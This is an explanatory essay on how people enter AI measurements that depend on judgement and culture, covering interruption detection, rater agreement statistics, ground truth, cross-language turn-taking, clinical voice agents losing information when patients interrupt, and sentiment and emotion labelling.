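# Human-in-the-loop design for AI measurements that depend on culture and context

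## What a perceiver-dependent measurement is, and where people enter it

Companies, clinics and online platforms use AI systems to score things that exist only in someone's judgement, such as whether a caller sounded annoyed, a post was hateful, or one person in a meeting cut another off. These scores are perceiver-dependent measures, which means their correct value depends on who is judging and in what setting, as well as on the recording or text. People have to supply the standard because no instrument can. Engineers call a system human-in-the-loop when it needs a person's judgement to run.

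Okamoto, Rashotte and Smith-Lovin (2002) analysed 86 videotaped discussions in *Measuring Interruption*. In one, undergraduates on a mock jury were agreeing on a sentence for a confessed criminal. One student said that a man in the case "doesn't remember that he was standing there", and a second student came in over the last five syllables with "'cause they told him that he had been shot".

The number of seconds that two voices overlap is a physical quantity that can be measured from the recording. People still decide where to put the microphones and how loud a sound must be to count as speech, but after that the measurement doesn't depend on who is listening.

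Whether the second student broke a written rule by taking the floor, meaning the right to speak at that moment, is a rule-based question, and the answer depends on the rule. Under one that the sociologists Candace West and Don Zimmerman proposed, a speaker interrupts by starting more than two syllables away from a point where the other person could have finished. A rater (a person who labels items) applying that rule marked the second student as interrupting. *Turn-taking Labeling Guidelines*, by Hirschberg, Benus and colleagues, uses a decision tree instead. Raters first set aside backchannels, short listener responses such as "uh-huh" that do not claim the floor. Where voices overlap, a newcomer who fails to get the floor is "butting in". If the newcomer gets the floor, the label is "overlap" when the first speaker's utterance was complete and "interruption" when it was not. The first student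 finished the sentence, so raters using the tree cannot label the moment "interruption", even though the syllable rule counts it as one. *Towards A Conversation-Analytic Taxonomy of Speech Overlap*, by Gervits and Scheutz, also distinguishes overlap from interruption.

Whether the second student interrupted rudely is a perceiver-dependent question. Okamoto and colleagues also gave the tapes to eight undergraduates, without a definition, and told them to mark whatever sounded to them like an interruption. None of them marked this case, and the researchers suspect that they heard the second student as helping. Calling an interruption rude also requires a judgement about offence. The student who was speaking, the one who came in and a stranger watching the tape could all judge that differently, even if they all heard every word correctly.

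Measurements that follow a coding rule can still depend on perception. In the decision tree, raters judge "intuitively" whether an utterance is complete, from intonation, syntax and meaning. Campolo's *Labels and Emotions* traces a similar history in emotion research. The psychologist Paul Ekman had asked viewers to match photographs of faces to one of six emotions. By the late 1970s, Ekman and Wallace Friesen had built a stricter alternative, a system of 44 observable facial movements that trained analysts could code without naming any emotion. Coding a minute of film took about an hour, after some 100 hours of training. Working out what a face expressed still required a dictionary linking movements to emotions, so the interpretive step had moved into the dictionary, where fewer people would look for it.

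### From construct to consequence

Suppose a company wants software that counts rude interruptions in its video meetings. Getting from that goal to a number takes several stages, and people make a choice at each one. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe most of these stages in terms borrowed from social science: a loose background concept, an explicit definition, the instruments built to fit that definition, and the resulting measurements.

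The **construct** is what the measurement is meant to capture. Someone at the company has to decide whether "rude interruption" means the hurt a speaker feels, a breach of the company's etiquette, or lost speaking time. Wallach and colleagues want this debated separately from the engineering, because people who could never inspect a classifier can still say which meaning matters to them.

An **operational definition** is the written rule that turns the construct into something a person can label or count. To measure demeaning text, for example, Wallach and colleagues first choose which social groups to cover, then list linguistic patterns such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and then add up how often those patterns occur. A different list of patterns would measure a different quantity, even if it were still called demeaning text.

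The **guideline** comes next and consists of the instructions and example cases that raters or a model follow. Its author also decides how much raters learn about the purpose of their work, which can affect their labels. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which raters judged, for example, whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code with the same wording. They were less likely to report a violation than to report the features that made it one. A rater who knows that the labels will be used in appraisals may well mark fewer interruptions.

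For the **labels**, someone chooses the raters, how many there are, and which answers they can give. Linguists, company staff and paid crowdworkers differ in knowledge and cost. The choice of answers can permanently remove information. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a widely used mushroom dataset whose makers grouped mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones, so users can no longer tell them apart.

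The **model** learns from whatever target its developers choose: a majority vote, the full spread of labels, or each rater's labels separately. The number of categories they choose also affects its accuracy. Högberg and colleagues report that a classifier of Martian terrain reached 74% accuracy with 14 terrain types, and that a new one reached 92% after the developers merged the types into five. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the people choosing a landing site needed the distinctions lost in the merge.

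The **score** aggregates the model's outputs, and someone has to pick the unit. Counting interruptions per meeting will make people who attend long meetings look bad, while counting them per minute of speech will do the same to someone who spoke only twice but started before others had finished both times.

The **consequence** comes last, and may be a private reminder to the speaker or a line in an appraisal. Wallach and colleagues hold that evidence of validity in one context does not carry over to another, so a score good enough for the reminder needs to be checked again before anyone uses it in the appraisal. Reading too much into a count is an old problem in this field. Zimmerman and West took their counts of interruptions as signs of men's dominance over women. Drew calls that line of research "now largely discredited" in *Quit talking while I'm interrupting*.

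### The people involved

The person who writes the guideline has the widest influence, since one sentence can change thousands of labels. Content moderation, where platforms decide which posts to remove, is an extreme example. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes how large platforms mostly forbid their frontline reviewers to use discretion. Policy teams write what they call "black and white codes", with instructions on when to escalate, and can examine only a tiny fraction of cases themselves. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of such rules in 2021.

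Raters label examples for training and testing, either before the system runs or alongside it. They usually never learn what happens to their labels. A reviewer of single cases sees a live item that the model has referred, and the reviewer's decision affects someone. A judge of appeals sees the same item again with an objection attached, and is best placed to notice when everyone applied the guideline correctly but the guideline itself is wrong. Automation changes how much of this work people do and at which points in the process they do it. Research that Chakrabarti and colleagues cite found that people still monitored the system, reviewed appeals, explained decisions and adjusted policies.

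The person being measured often has no part in this process, but may hold the most relevant facts. Murray, a critic of syllable counting whose work Okamoto and colleagues tested, argued that people weigh both speakers' intentions, how long someone has been talking, and whether someone has a special claim to reply, for instance to an attack. Much of this is missing from transcripts. Still, the participants' own testimony can't serve as an answer key either. Murray cited research in which people listening to recordings of their own conversations could not always say whose turn it was.

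### Agreement beyond chance

If no answer key exists, the first thing to check is whether raters agree with one another. Raw percentages flatter them, because two people labelling at random will agree quite often. An agreement coefficient measures how far they agree beyond chance, with 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance. The best known for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

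Let two raters judge 100 clips:

| | B: "interruption" | B: "not" |
|---|---|---|
| **A: "interruption"** | 30 | 15 |
| **A: "not"** | 15 | 40 |

They agree on 70 clips, so observed agreement is 0.70. Each says "interruption" on 45 clips and "not" on 55. If they had labelled at random at those rates, they would both say "interruption" with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 and both say "not" with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, so expected agreement is 0.505. Kappa is then 0.195 / 0.495, or about 0.39. Krippendorff's alpha extends this to any number of raters and to items that some raters skipped. It compares the disagreement observed among all available pairs of labels with the disagreement expected by chance.

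Kappa is sensitive to how common the label is. If the raters still agree on 70 clips but interruptions are rare, so that both say "interruption" on 2 clips and "not" on 68, expected agreement rises to about 0.72 and kappa falls slightly below zero. A similar effect may have influenced the results in *A Multi-Layered Annotation Protocol for Polyadic Conversation* (Dourado, Lorenzen and colleagues, 2025), a study of four-person conversations in Danish. When two raters labelled whether a stretch of talk was complete, they reached 0.94 on F1, which measures how well labels match without allowing for chance, but a mean kappa of only 0.456. For backchannels, F1 was lower, at 0.832, but kappa was much higher, at 0.754. Dourado and colleagues attribute the gap to unbalanced categories and to completeness being more subjective.

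Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, point out that careless raters, vague guidelines and honest differences of view can all produce the same low coefficient, so the coefficient alone cannot show why raters disagreed. Low coefficients are also common well outside the study of manners. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, cite kappas of 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer and 0.29 for detecting ischemia, a shortage of blood supply, from brain recordings.

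### When the minority is not mistaken

When raters disagree on a label, developers usually treat the majority's answer as ground truth, the reference they use to train and test a model. This works well if each item has a right answer and raters make occasional, random errors, because the errors tend to cancel out.

Now suppose that ten raters split six to four on every clip, and that none of them is careless. A model that always gives the majority label scores 100% accuracy, although four of the ten raters disagree with it on every clip. A second model that gives the minority label on half the clips scores 50%. The first model matches 60% of the raters' individual judgements and the second matches 50%. Scoring against the majority label therefore turns a ten-point gap into a fifty-point gap, and it obscures the fact that no single answer could have matched more than six of the ten raters.

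It matters which raters are in the minority. Fleisig and colleagues separate two meanings of "bias" that people often confuse: being far from the average rating and being prejudiced. When the outlier belongs to the community whose speech is being judged, the average rating may be the prejudiced one. They cite evidence that aggregated labels agree disproportionately with white raters, and interviews in which practitioners could not tell minority opinion from noise. Basile and colleagues add a case where the majority is plainly wrong, when an item is so hard that most raters get it wrong and outnumber the real experts.

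Keeping every label does not fully solve this. Fleisig and colleagues note that even researchers who model disagreement mostly go back to majority labels for evaluation. They say this is because a model usually has to give one answer, and the field has no accepted way to grade one answer against many.

### Is ground truth found or made?

Högberg and colleagues take the broadest position, arguing that every ground truth, even one based on direct measurement, is a human construction that depends on decisions about what to observe, which categories to use and whom to trust with the labels. In a catalogue of fresh craters on Mars, for example, a crater counted as fresh only if an earlier image showed the same ground without it, so some new craters were probably recorded as old because no earlier image was available. They also note that raters labelling sentiment can disagree about whether a statement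 is positive, negative or neutral, and that some of these disagreements are not mistakes. They want developers to claim only "situated reliability", meaning reliability in a stated context, and to build several ground truths for one task and compare the results. They answer the objection that better data would solve the problem by arguing that more data may improve performance but cannot remove these choices.

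This position seems right, but it is too general to give a designer much help in telling questions that more evidence would settle from questions that it would not. An earlier photograph would settle the age of a crater, for example, but no further recording would settle whether the student in the mock jury was rude.

On the opposing view, most of the trouble comes from lazy definitions and a good written one removes it. The best evidence is an experiment by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement, on a version of kappa for more than two raters, came out like this:

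| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did no better than no definition. Adding detail did improve the results, which is striking for a subject as contested as hate speech.

Chakrabarti and colleagues built a product on the same idea. CoPE is a small language model that takes a written policy and a post and determines whether the post falls under the policy. To make the policies precise enough for training, the team had one AI system reword each draft and another label posts under both wordings. They then studied the mismatches and revised the policy until the two sets of labels matched at an F1 above 0.9. In tests against labels made under its policies, CoPE scored 91% on hate speech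 and 73% on harassment. The team concedes that highly subjective categories may never be defined precisely enough, but says that the need for precision at least forces people to spell out their criteria.

How much this proves depends on what one wanted to measure. The team left out criteria that call for subjective interpretation, such as inferring an author's intentions. That is sensible engineering, but it excludes much of what makes an interruption rude. Raters can also agree without being right about the construct. The syllable rule leaves them little to disagree about, yet it counted a remark as an interruption when none of eight listeners heard it as one. Röttger and colleagues don't claim more than their data support. They call detailed guidelines "prescriptive", because raters apply one chosen belief, and contrast them with "descriptive" labelling, which surveys raters' own beliefs.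 They consider neither better in general, though a platform enforcing its own policy needs the prescriptive kind. They also expect some subjectivity to remain under any guideline, since no author foresees every case.

Later work supports that last point. Rair and colleagues studied a scheme meant to give each sentence in commercial documents a single label for the kind of benefit it promises a buyer. Experts had broken three categories into nine yes-or-no criteria, but nearly half of the sentences that fit any category fit more than one. Dourado and colleagues spent weeks in workshops refining their rules for Danish conversation, and found that most disagreements came from equally valid readings of the same conversation.

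A fair number of people now hold a middle position. *From Disagreement to Understanding* treats vague instructions as a design flaw that clearer instructions can fix, and distinguishes them from ambiguity in the item itself.

*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) observes that raters will disagree even about a perfectly clear item if the instructions omit edge cases. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) similarly distinguishes disagreement that better design can reduce from disagreement that follows raters' partisanship, race or gender and reflects real differences in evaluation. Telling the two apart in a given dataset requires dedicated methods. The implication for the company's meeting software is still fairly clear. A guideline can define what counts as talking over someone, but for rudeness it also has to state whose judgement the score should represent.

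## Interruption: what a recording shows and what a listener decides

Different judges can give the same recording different interruption scores, as the linguist Katherine Hilton showed in a Stanford doctoral dissertation, *What does an interruption sound like?* (2018). Hilton had 5,000 speakers of American English listen to scripted audio clips and say whether the people in them seemed friendly and engaged, whether they were listening to one another, and whether anyone was trying to interrupt. Earlier researchers had mostly used recordings of natural conversation. Hilton's adviser, Penny Eckert, told Stanford News that each had defined an interruption differently, so their results did not generalise (*Stanford researcher examines how people perceive interruptions in conversation*).

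Listeners tended to hear an interruption when one speaker overlapped the other for a long time while talking louder and faster. However, how the second speaker's words related to the first speaker's mattered more than the amount of overlap. In the clips that almost everyone found highly interruptive, the second speaker also changed the subject or raised their voice. A computer can measure loudness and speed directly, but recognising a change of subject requires following the conversation.

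Listeners disagreed about clips in which two people talked at once while agreeing and staying on topic. The people Hilton calls high-intensity speakers, who are generally uncomfortable with silence, found these conversations friendlier and more engaged than ones with pauses between turns. Low-intensity speakers heard any simultaneous talk as a rude interruption, whatever the two people were saying. These groups are the ends of a spectrum, and most listeners probably fall in between. In an earlier experiment with 500 people, reported in *The Perception of Overlapping Speech* (2016), Hilton similarly found that pitch and loudness changed how listeners judged an overlap, but that the effect depended on each listener's style and attitudes.

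In the highly interruptive clips, male listeners were more likely to rate a woman who interrupted as ruder, less friendly and less intelligent than a man performing the same script. Female listeners showed no significant bias either way. The actors' delivery might explain part of the gap, since a man and a woman cannot produce identical recordings. But the female listeners heard the same clips, and would presumably have noticed if the women had simply sounded harsher. Almost everyone agreed that these clips contained an interruption. Raters could therefore agree very well that an interruption occurred and still pass on to software a bias about how rude it was. That bias would matter a good deal in an appraisal, or in a tool that gives clinicians feedback on how they talk.

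Hilton concludes that calling something an interruption is a subjective, context-dependent judgement about who is entitled to speak at a given moment and on a given topic. On this view, people can interrupt without overlapping, by breaking into something longer than a single turn, such as a story. The experiment supports this conclusion better for some moments than for others. Nearly all listeners objected when someone talked over another person and changed the subject, so a detector could reasonably report that regardless of whose judgement applies. Listeners had no such consensus about friendly overlap, so its label would depend largely on the mix of high- and low-intensity people among the raters.

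### Timing and style across languages

All of Hilton's listeners spoke American English, and listeners in Copenhagen or Mumbai might divide differently. Research across languages has mostly measured timing, which is easier to compare. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, studied ten languages to test anthropologists' reports that cultures differ greatly in when people start to speak. In all ten, speakers generally avoided talking at once and kept silences short, but the average gap varied. For answers to yes-or-no questions, a later review, *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, gives an average gap of 208 milliseconds across the ten languages, with about 7 in Japanese and about 469 in Danish. People also answered faster when the questioner was looking at them, which a detector working from audio alone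 cannot take into account.

Stivers and colleagues believe that people are so sensitive to tempo that these small differences feel dramatic, and that this explains the anthropologists' reports. The true range may be wider than the ten languages suggested. *Expanded transition spaces* cites an average gap of 0.75 seconds over 62 questions and answers in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia. That is about 50% longer than the longest average in the ten-language study, although differences in method rule out a direct comparison. Another review, *Human turn-taking development*, cites a study of 24 languages with an average gap of 59 milliseconds between turns.

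These findings are compatible with Hilton's, because these researchers measured when people usually start speaking, while Hilton asked what listeners think of someone who starts early. Small differences in timing can also cause unintended overlap. Suppose someone used to almost instant answers asks a question of a colleague who usually takes half a second to reply. The first person hears silence and adds a few words, and the colleague starts answering during them. Software would log an overlap that the colleague started.

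Misunderstandings like this also happen within one country and one language. Deborah Tannen's *New York Jewish Conversational Style* (1981) opens with a woman asking a man how often his acting group works. He asks whether she means rehearsals or performances, and she answers "Both". He laughs uneasily, says her answer was like a bullet, and asks whether her aggressiveness broke up her marriage. In *When is an overlap not an interruption?* (1983), Tannen proposed that speakers differ in when they expect overlap, what they mean by it and how they interpret it. People with what she calls a high-involvement style talk along with others to show enthusiasm. The radio programme A Way with Words explains in *differing conversational styles* that people with a "high considerateness" style pause more and may feel interrupted or dismissed around high-involvement speakers.

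Tannen goes further in *Don't Just Sit There Interrupt*, arguing that if this kind of talk leads to an interruption, the speaker who stopped created it. Arlene Francis, who was interviewing Tannen on the radio, could not accept this. A woman who heard a tape of another interview objected that interrupting had more to do with manners than with culture.

Tannen's claim seems too strong as a statement about blame, since some people talk over others so forcefully that stopping is the only sensible response. But it is a good point about measurement. If a rule counts an interruption only when the newcomer gets the floor, the count depends partly on how readily the first speaker gives way. Colleagues will have higher totals if that speaker falls silent at once than if they talk straight through the same remarks.

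There is much less evidence about how listeners outside the United States judge overlap. *Turn-Taking and Vocal Coordination in Mother–Child Mixed-Hearing Dyads* cites ethnographers' reports that Italian speakers tolerate simultaneous speech more than English speakers do, but a company operating in Milan would need something closer to Hilton's experiment, run with Italian listeners.

### How a detector finds an interruption

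Software usually turns a recording into a count of interruptions in about four steps, though some systems merge or skip one. The first is voice activity detection, which marks when each person is speaking. This works best when every speaker has a separate channel. An early Microsoft project, described in *Improving Meeting Inclusiveness using Speech Interruption Analysis* (Fu, Fan and colleagues, 2022), could rely on the company's Teams software to keep remote participants' audio separate. In older research recordings of people sharing a room, each headset also picked up the voices of people nearby.

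Next, the program compares the channels and marks the overlaps, and designers usually discard some of them. Fu and colleagues kept an overlap only if the second speaker had been silent for at least three seconds and then spoke for at least 0.3 seconds, because they did not want their software to react too often in active discussions. The three-second limit also restricts what counts as an interruption, because it excludes anyone who spoke two seconds earlier.

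The third step is a transcript, which helps to separate "right" from "right, but we tried that". Xia, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Interruption Detection in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, define an interruption as a turn that starts with a new communicative intent and gives the other speaker reason to yield. To build a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems, they had language models read each overlapping turn and mark the word where acknowledgement gave way to something new. Systems that ignore the words do badly on this test. One that treated any speech as an interruption had a false-interruption rate of about 91% on the English recordings. One weakness of the benchmark is that tone of voice, which influenced Hilton's listeners, did not affect the answer key, because the language models worked from text.

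Finally, a classifier labels each event, typically as a turn, a backchannel or an interruption. Some earlier research suggested that pitch and loudness might be enough for this. Sikveland and Zeitlyn tested the idea on 38 calls to a UK call centre in *Using prosodic cues to identify dialogue acts*. They labelled 42 overlaps as competitive, meaning that at least one person was observably trying to speak at the other's expense, and 246 as non-competitive. Competitive overlaps tended to be louder, but a model using only pitch and loudness misclassified 20 of 84 overlaps, about a quarter, in a sample with 42 of each kind.

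In one of their recorded calls, for example, a support agent describes how she once managed to shut down her office's computer system. The caller laughs over her, and her voice gets louder and higher as she reaches the punchline. Judging by sound alone, she could be defending her turn to speak, but they are enjoying the story together.

Fu and colleagues used a more capable model, trained on large amounts of speech, that could pick up some of the wording as well as the sound. It still had trouble telling backchannels from failed interruptions, in which someone tries to take the floor but doesn't succeed. Both are short bursts of speech while somebody else keeps talking. The model classified 47 of the 250 failed interruptions in the test set as backchannels.

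### How the definition changes the count

Fu and colleagues' raters sorted about 40,000 clips of overlapping speech from meetings. The number of interruptions in that collection depends on which labels one includes:

| What counts as an interruption | Clips |
|---|---|
| Any overlap | 40,020 |
| Any attempt to take the floor | 17,420 |
| Only attempts that succeed | 12,630 |

A system that counted every overlap as an interruption would report more than three times as many interruptions as one that required the new speaker to take the floor. Backchannels were the largest category, with 18,560 clips.

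The Microsoft team cared most about the 4,790 failed attempts to interrupt. In a survey at the company, the top suggestion for making meetings more inclusive was to help remote participants interrupt. The team therefore wanted software that would detect a failed attempt and prompt the person to use the raise-hand button. Their model caught about half of the failed interruptions, with a false alarm rate of 1%. For this purpose, a successful interruption is a good outcome, and quieter people may never have been able to join the conversation in a meeting with few interruptions.

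*Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (Cao, Moon and colleagues, 2025) counts expressions of agreement as interruptions, which others would leave out. Before designing their robot, the team coded 246 interruptions in popular YouTube videos of discussions, talk shows and press briefings. In 77 of these, the second person was expressing agreement, and the speaker carried on in all but one. A scheme that labelled those 77 as backchannels would count about 170 interruptions. Distinguishing agreement from challenges was useful for the robot, which kept talking through agreement but gave way to challenges. By the team's count, it successfully handled 104 of the 111 interruptions in its trials.

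A program that looks for overlapping speech also misses some interruptions. In *The Impact of Background Speech on Interruption Detection in Collaborative Groups*, Bradford, Krishnaswamy and Blanchard (2025) studied recordings of ten groups of three solving a puzzle with blocks and a scale, with the aim of helping teachers keep track of students working in small groups. Human raters had already labelled the interruptions, and 103 of them, roughly a quarter of the total, had no overlapping speech. In one, a participant got as far as "Yeah, it's..." and another came in during the lull. Hilton's account allows for silent interruptions like this one.

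In a quiet recording of a single group, treating every overlap in speech as an interruption worked fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.82 compared with about 0.57 for random guessing. When Bradford and colleagues simulated a classroom by combining the audio from all ten groups, the score fell to 0.52, about the level of guessing, because people at different tables constantly overlap without interrupting one another. A model trained on the transcript and the sound scored 0.75 on the mixed audio. This was better than relying on overlap, but less useful to a teacher than the score suggests. The mixed audio had so few silences to divide the speech that segments containing interruptions averaged about 20 seconds, so a correct answer often meant only that someone had interrupted at some point in the segment.

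### Why trained raters can still agree

Raters can agree about interruptions even though so much depends on the listener. For the benchmark *TURNBENCH*, Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 hours of two-person conversation of six types (casual, task-oriented, instructional, collaborative, argumentative and narrative). Three raters labelled every segment, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78. Röttger and colleagues' raters reached the same figure on hate speech when given detailed guidelines.

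This is compatible with Hilton's results because the raters were answering a different question. They studied guidelines and audio examples, passed a test against reference labels, and then judged whether a listener had taken the floor from someone mid-turn. They labeled any response that did not claim the floor a "backchannel", however long it lasted. Raters can apply that rule without considering whether they would have minded the response.

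In processing their labels, Jiang and colleagues also removed much of what Hilton's listeners disagreed about. Raters chose from 17 detailed labels, with separate ones for cooperative and competitive interruptions. The team merged those two before calculating agreement because no publicly available system predicts the difference. Eagerly finishing a friend's sentence and talking over an opponent therefore count as the same event, provided the interrupter gets the floor in both cases.

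The team then excluded contested events from the scoring, keeping an event only if at least two raters gave it the same label and marked start and end times within 200 milliseconds of each other's. This preserved 85.8% of what the raters had marked. In most of the remaining cases, the raters agreed on the timing but not on the label, typically because they disagreed about whether an overlapping voice had taken the floor. Dropping these events does not raise the kappa, but it does mean that no system is tested on them. Fu and colleagues had similarly trained their model only on clips where at least five of seven crowdworkers agreed.

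Agreement on interruptions alone could well be lower than the kappa of 0.78, which covers all the speech in the corpus. Only 1,151 of the 32,820 events that survived were interruptions that took the floor. Raters had marked about two interruptions a minute, which would be roughly 3,700 over 30 hours. Failed attempts, which the benchmark sets aside, may explain part of the difference, and disagreement probably explains much of the rest.

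A floor-taking rule is a sensible choice for a voice assistant, which mainly has to determine whether to stop talking. It would be a mistake for a manager to take the same figure as evidence that software can detect rudeness. Jiang and colleagues also released each rater's labels separately so that others can study the disagreements.

They then tested 14 systems. The systems' accuracy at detecting the end of a turn varied little between types of conversation, but their rate of false alarms about interruptions varied a lot. Every system that tried to detect interruptions was more likely to mistake a backchannel or a noise for one in casual conversation than in an argument. The strongest, a predictor called VAP, found 94.5% of interruptions overall. It mistook about 13% of backchannels and noises for interruptions in casual conversation and 9% in arguments. Casual speakers also produced more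 backchannels, 5.2 a minute compared with 3.1 in arguments. Leaving noises aside, these figures imply about 0.7 false alarms a minute in casual conversation and 0.3 in arguments. In a meeting tool, such errors would make a friendly, attentive team look more disruptive than it is.

An interruption can sound exactly like a backchannel at its first syllable, and the difference may only become clear seconds later, when one of the speakers gives way. Software that analyses a meeting afterwards can use what happened next, but a voice assistant has to classify the sound while the other person is still talking. VAP typically took about a second to detect an interruption. OpenAI's simpler voice-activity mode took less than a fifth of a second, but it also reacted to 46% of the backchannels and noises.

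### When a patient interrupts the software

A voice agent that stops for a patient has to keep track of what it had left to say. In many clinical phone systems, speech recognition passes the patient's words to a language model, and a speech synthesiser reads out the model's reply. If the patient cuts in, the system stops speaking and saves only the part of the reply it has already spoken to its record of the call. The rest is lost unless the model generates it again.

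In *When Patients Cut In*, published in August 2026, Ellis, Hazel and colleagues at the company Ufonia and Newcastle University tested how often that happens. They simulated follow-up calls after cataract surgery, using language models to play the patient, decide when to interrupt and choose the word at which to cut the agent off. In some calls the agent had to ask whether the patient's eye was red. In others the patient asked whether sensitivity to bright light was normal. To answer completely, the agent had to say that some sensitivity is normal, that significant pain or a red and painful eye needs assessment, and that sunglasses help in mild cases.

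The team ran each main test 30 times per model, both with and without an interruption. They chose four fast models with reasoning switched off, since a caller will not wait several seconds for each reply. Without interruptions, the agents almost always asked about redness, and only Llama ever gave an incomplete answer about light, in 4 of 30 calls. With interruptions, they failed to ask the question or to give the complete answer in these shares of calls:

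| What the patient did | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said "no" before the redness question was complete | 40% | 83% | 77% | 37% |
| Raised another symptom during the redness question | 0% | 23% | 50% | 30% |
| Changed the subject during the answer about light | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Said "okay, thanks" during the answer about light | 23% | 73% | 100% | 83% |

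When the patient changed the subject during the answer about light, no model went back to finish the answer. In a typical call, the patient interrupted before the agent had said when to seek help. The agent answered the new question and never gave that advice, so a real patient might not have learned that a red and painful eye needs attention. Even with instructions to resume after an interruption, three of the models failed all ten of their further trials, and Gemini failed nine of its ten.

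The "okay, thanks" result may matter more in practice. The patient is only acknowledging what the agent has said so far, much as a listener does with a backchannel, but most of the models treated the answer as complete. Ellis and colleagues also reviewed 35 real calls from a deployed agent and found 27 overlaps at safety-critical points. In 17, the patient responded to the first part of the agent's message as if it were the whole message. In 7, the patient anticipated the rest and answered early. Only 3 were competitive, the kind of overlap that caused every model to fail in the simulation.

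No model was the most reliable in every situation, and small changes in wording had large effects. When the patient began with "sorry to interrupt" before raising another symptom, Gemini's failure rate on the redness question fell from 67% to zero, but GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 60% to 77%. People soften interruptions in different ways, which vary with language, so Ellis and colleagues suggest that some groups of patients might lose more information than others. They did not test this, since every simulated patient spoke English and had the same basic persona. The simulation also used only text, without the timing and tone of a real call.

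The researchers avoided judging what counts as rude by scoring whether the agent had delivered particular pieces of information. Two human raters checked 60 calls of each kind. They agreed on all 60 calls about the redness question and on 55 of 60 about the light-sensitivity answer. Their disagreements were mainly over how strictly to judge the advice on seeking help. Ellis and colleagues propose an agent that keeps a checklist of what it must ask and say, and returns to anything unfinished before the call ends. They have not tested this design, and people with clinical knowledge would need to write a new checklist for each type of follow-up.

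## Sentiment, emotion and offence across languages and cultures

Sentiment software labels text as positive, negative or neutral, and emotion software assigns finer labels such as joy or anger. Either kind of label can describe what the writer felt, what the words conventionally express, or how a particular reader takes them. These are usually the same for a message like "I'm so angry right now". When they differ, raters have to choose which one to label unless their guidelines specify it.

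*Reasoning Beyond Labels* (Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) examines WhatsApp messages from two health groups for young people living with HIV in Nairobi. One member wrote, "Yes I eat too much iz it normal". One of the two Kenyan raters labelled this negative because the writer seemed worried, and the other labelled it neutral because it was a request for information. They disagreed because the first was judging the writer's feelings and the second the purpose of the message, not because either had misread it.

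Raters can disagree more when they have more labels to choose from. In 2020, a team from Google, Stanford and Amazon built GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments, by asking people to tag each comment with any of 28 emotion categories. One comment read, "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five raters gave five different answers: excitement and joy; approval and relief; admiration; gratitude; and approval and desire. As Kucharski explains in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, the consensus version of the dataset kept a label only if at least two raters had chosen it. The comment was therefore labelled "approval", which three of the five had not chosen. Someone who replied to Kucharski's article thought the comment mostly expressed annoyance at the wait.

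Kucharski also scored the raters against the consensus labels, and most of them matched poorly. A language model that the GoEmotions team had trained on those labels reached an F1 of 0.46, higher than 87% of the raters. This does not mean the model understood emotions better than they did, because it had learned to predict the result of a two-vote rule, which none of the raters were trying to do.

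Even simple wording can convey different sentiments to different readers. In *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a film "childish", which may be a recommendation to someone choosing a film for young children and a warning to everyone else. The team compared labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o with crowdworkers' scores for about 150,000 sentences and phrases from film reviews. They agreed on about 71% of them. Where they differed, GPT-4o's label was the more negative one about three-quarters of the time.

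The researchers then read 457 of the cases where one source labelled the sentence positive and the other negative. Many depended on something outside the review, such as the viewer's age, ethnicity or politics, or knowledge of the director's other films. One reviewer praised a documentary that "should shame Americans". The crowdworkers gave the sentence 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, but GPT-4o labelled it negative, presumably because shame is unpleasant.

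Some of this disagreement came from the study's design. The prompt told GPT-4o not to use any context from outside the text, so it was almost bound to have trouble with sentences that depend on context. The researchers also counted any average of 0.4 or below as negative. "Shrewd feminist fairy tale" scored 0.39, so it was counted as a case of opposite judgements even though its raters were close to neutral on average. A company analysing its own reviews could avoid both problems by telling raters and the model who the intended audience is and by keeping the scores as numbers.

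### What a face or a voice reveals

Faces raise similar questions, and psychologists have argued for decades about how closely the answers are linked. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) say that researchers have confused three things: how people produce expressions, how accurately others infer feelings from them, and how others respond to a face regardless of what the person feels. They attribute this confusion to the assumption that a face directly shows what a person feels.

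Basic emotion theory comes closest to that assumption. The theory goes back to Darwin. Paul Ekman, whose photographs and coding system were discussed earlier, championed it for half a century. According to the theory, people everywhere show and recognise a small set of emotions, each with a typical pattern of facial movements. Real faces vary around these patterns, and supporters attribute the variation to other causes. *When You're Smiling* lists these as social rules about showing emotion, attempts to control the emotion, and local culture.

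The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett developed the rival theory of constructed emotion, according to which emotions have no such patterns and people construct them from bodily sensations, the situation and concepts they have learned. On this view, an angry person may scowl, smile or show nothing, and none of these is a distorted version of a standard angry face.

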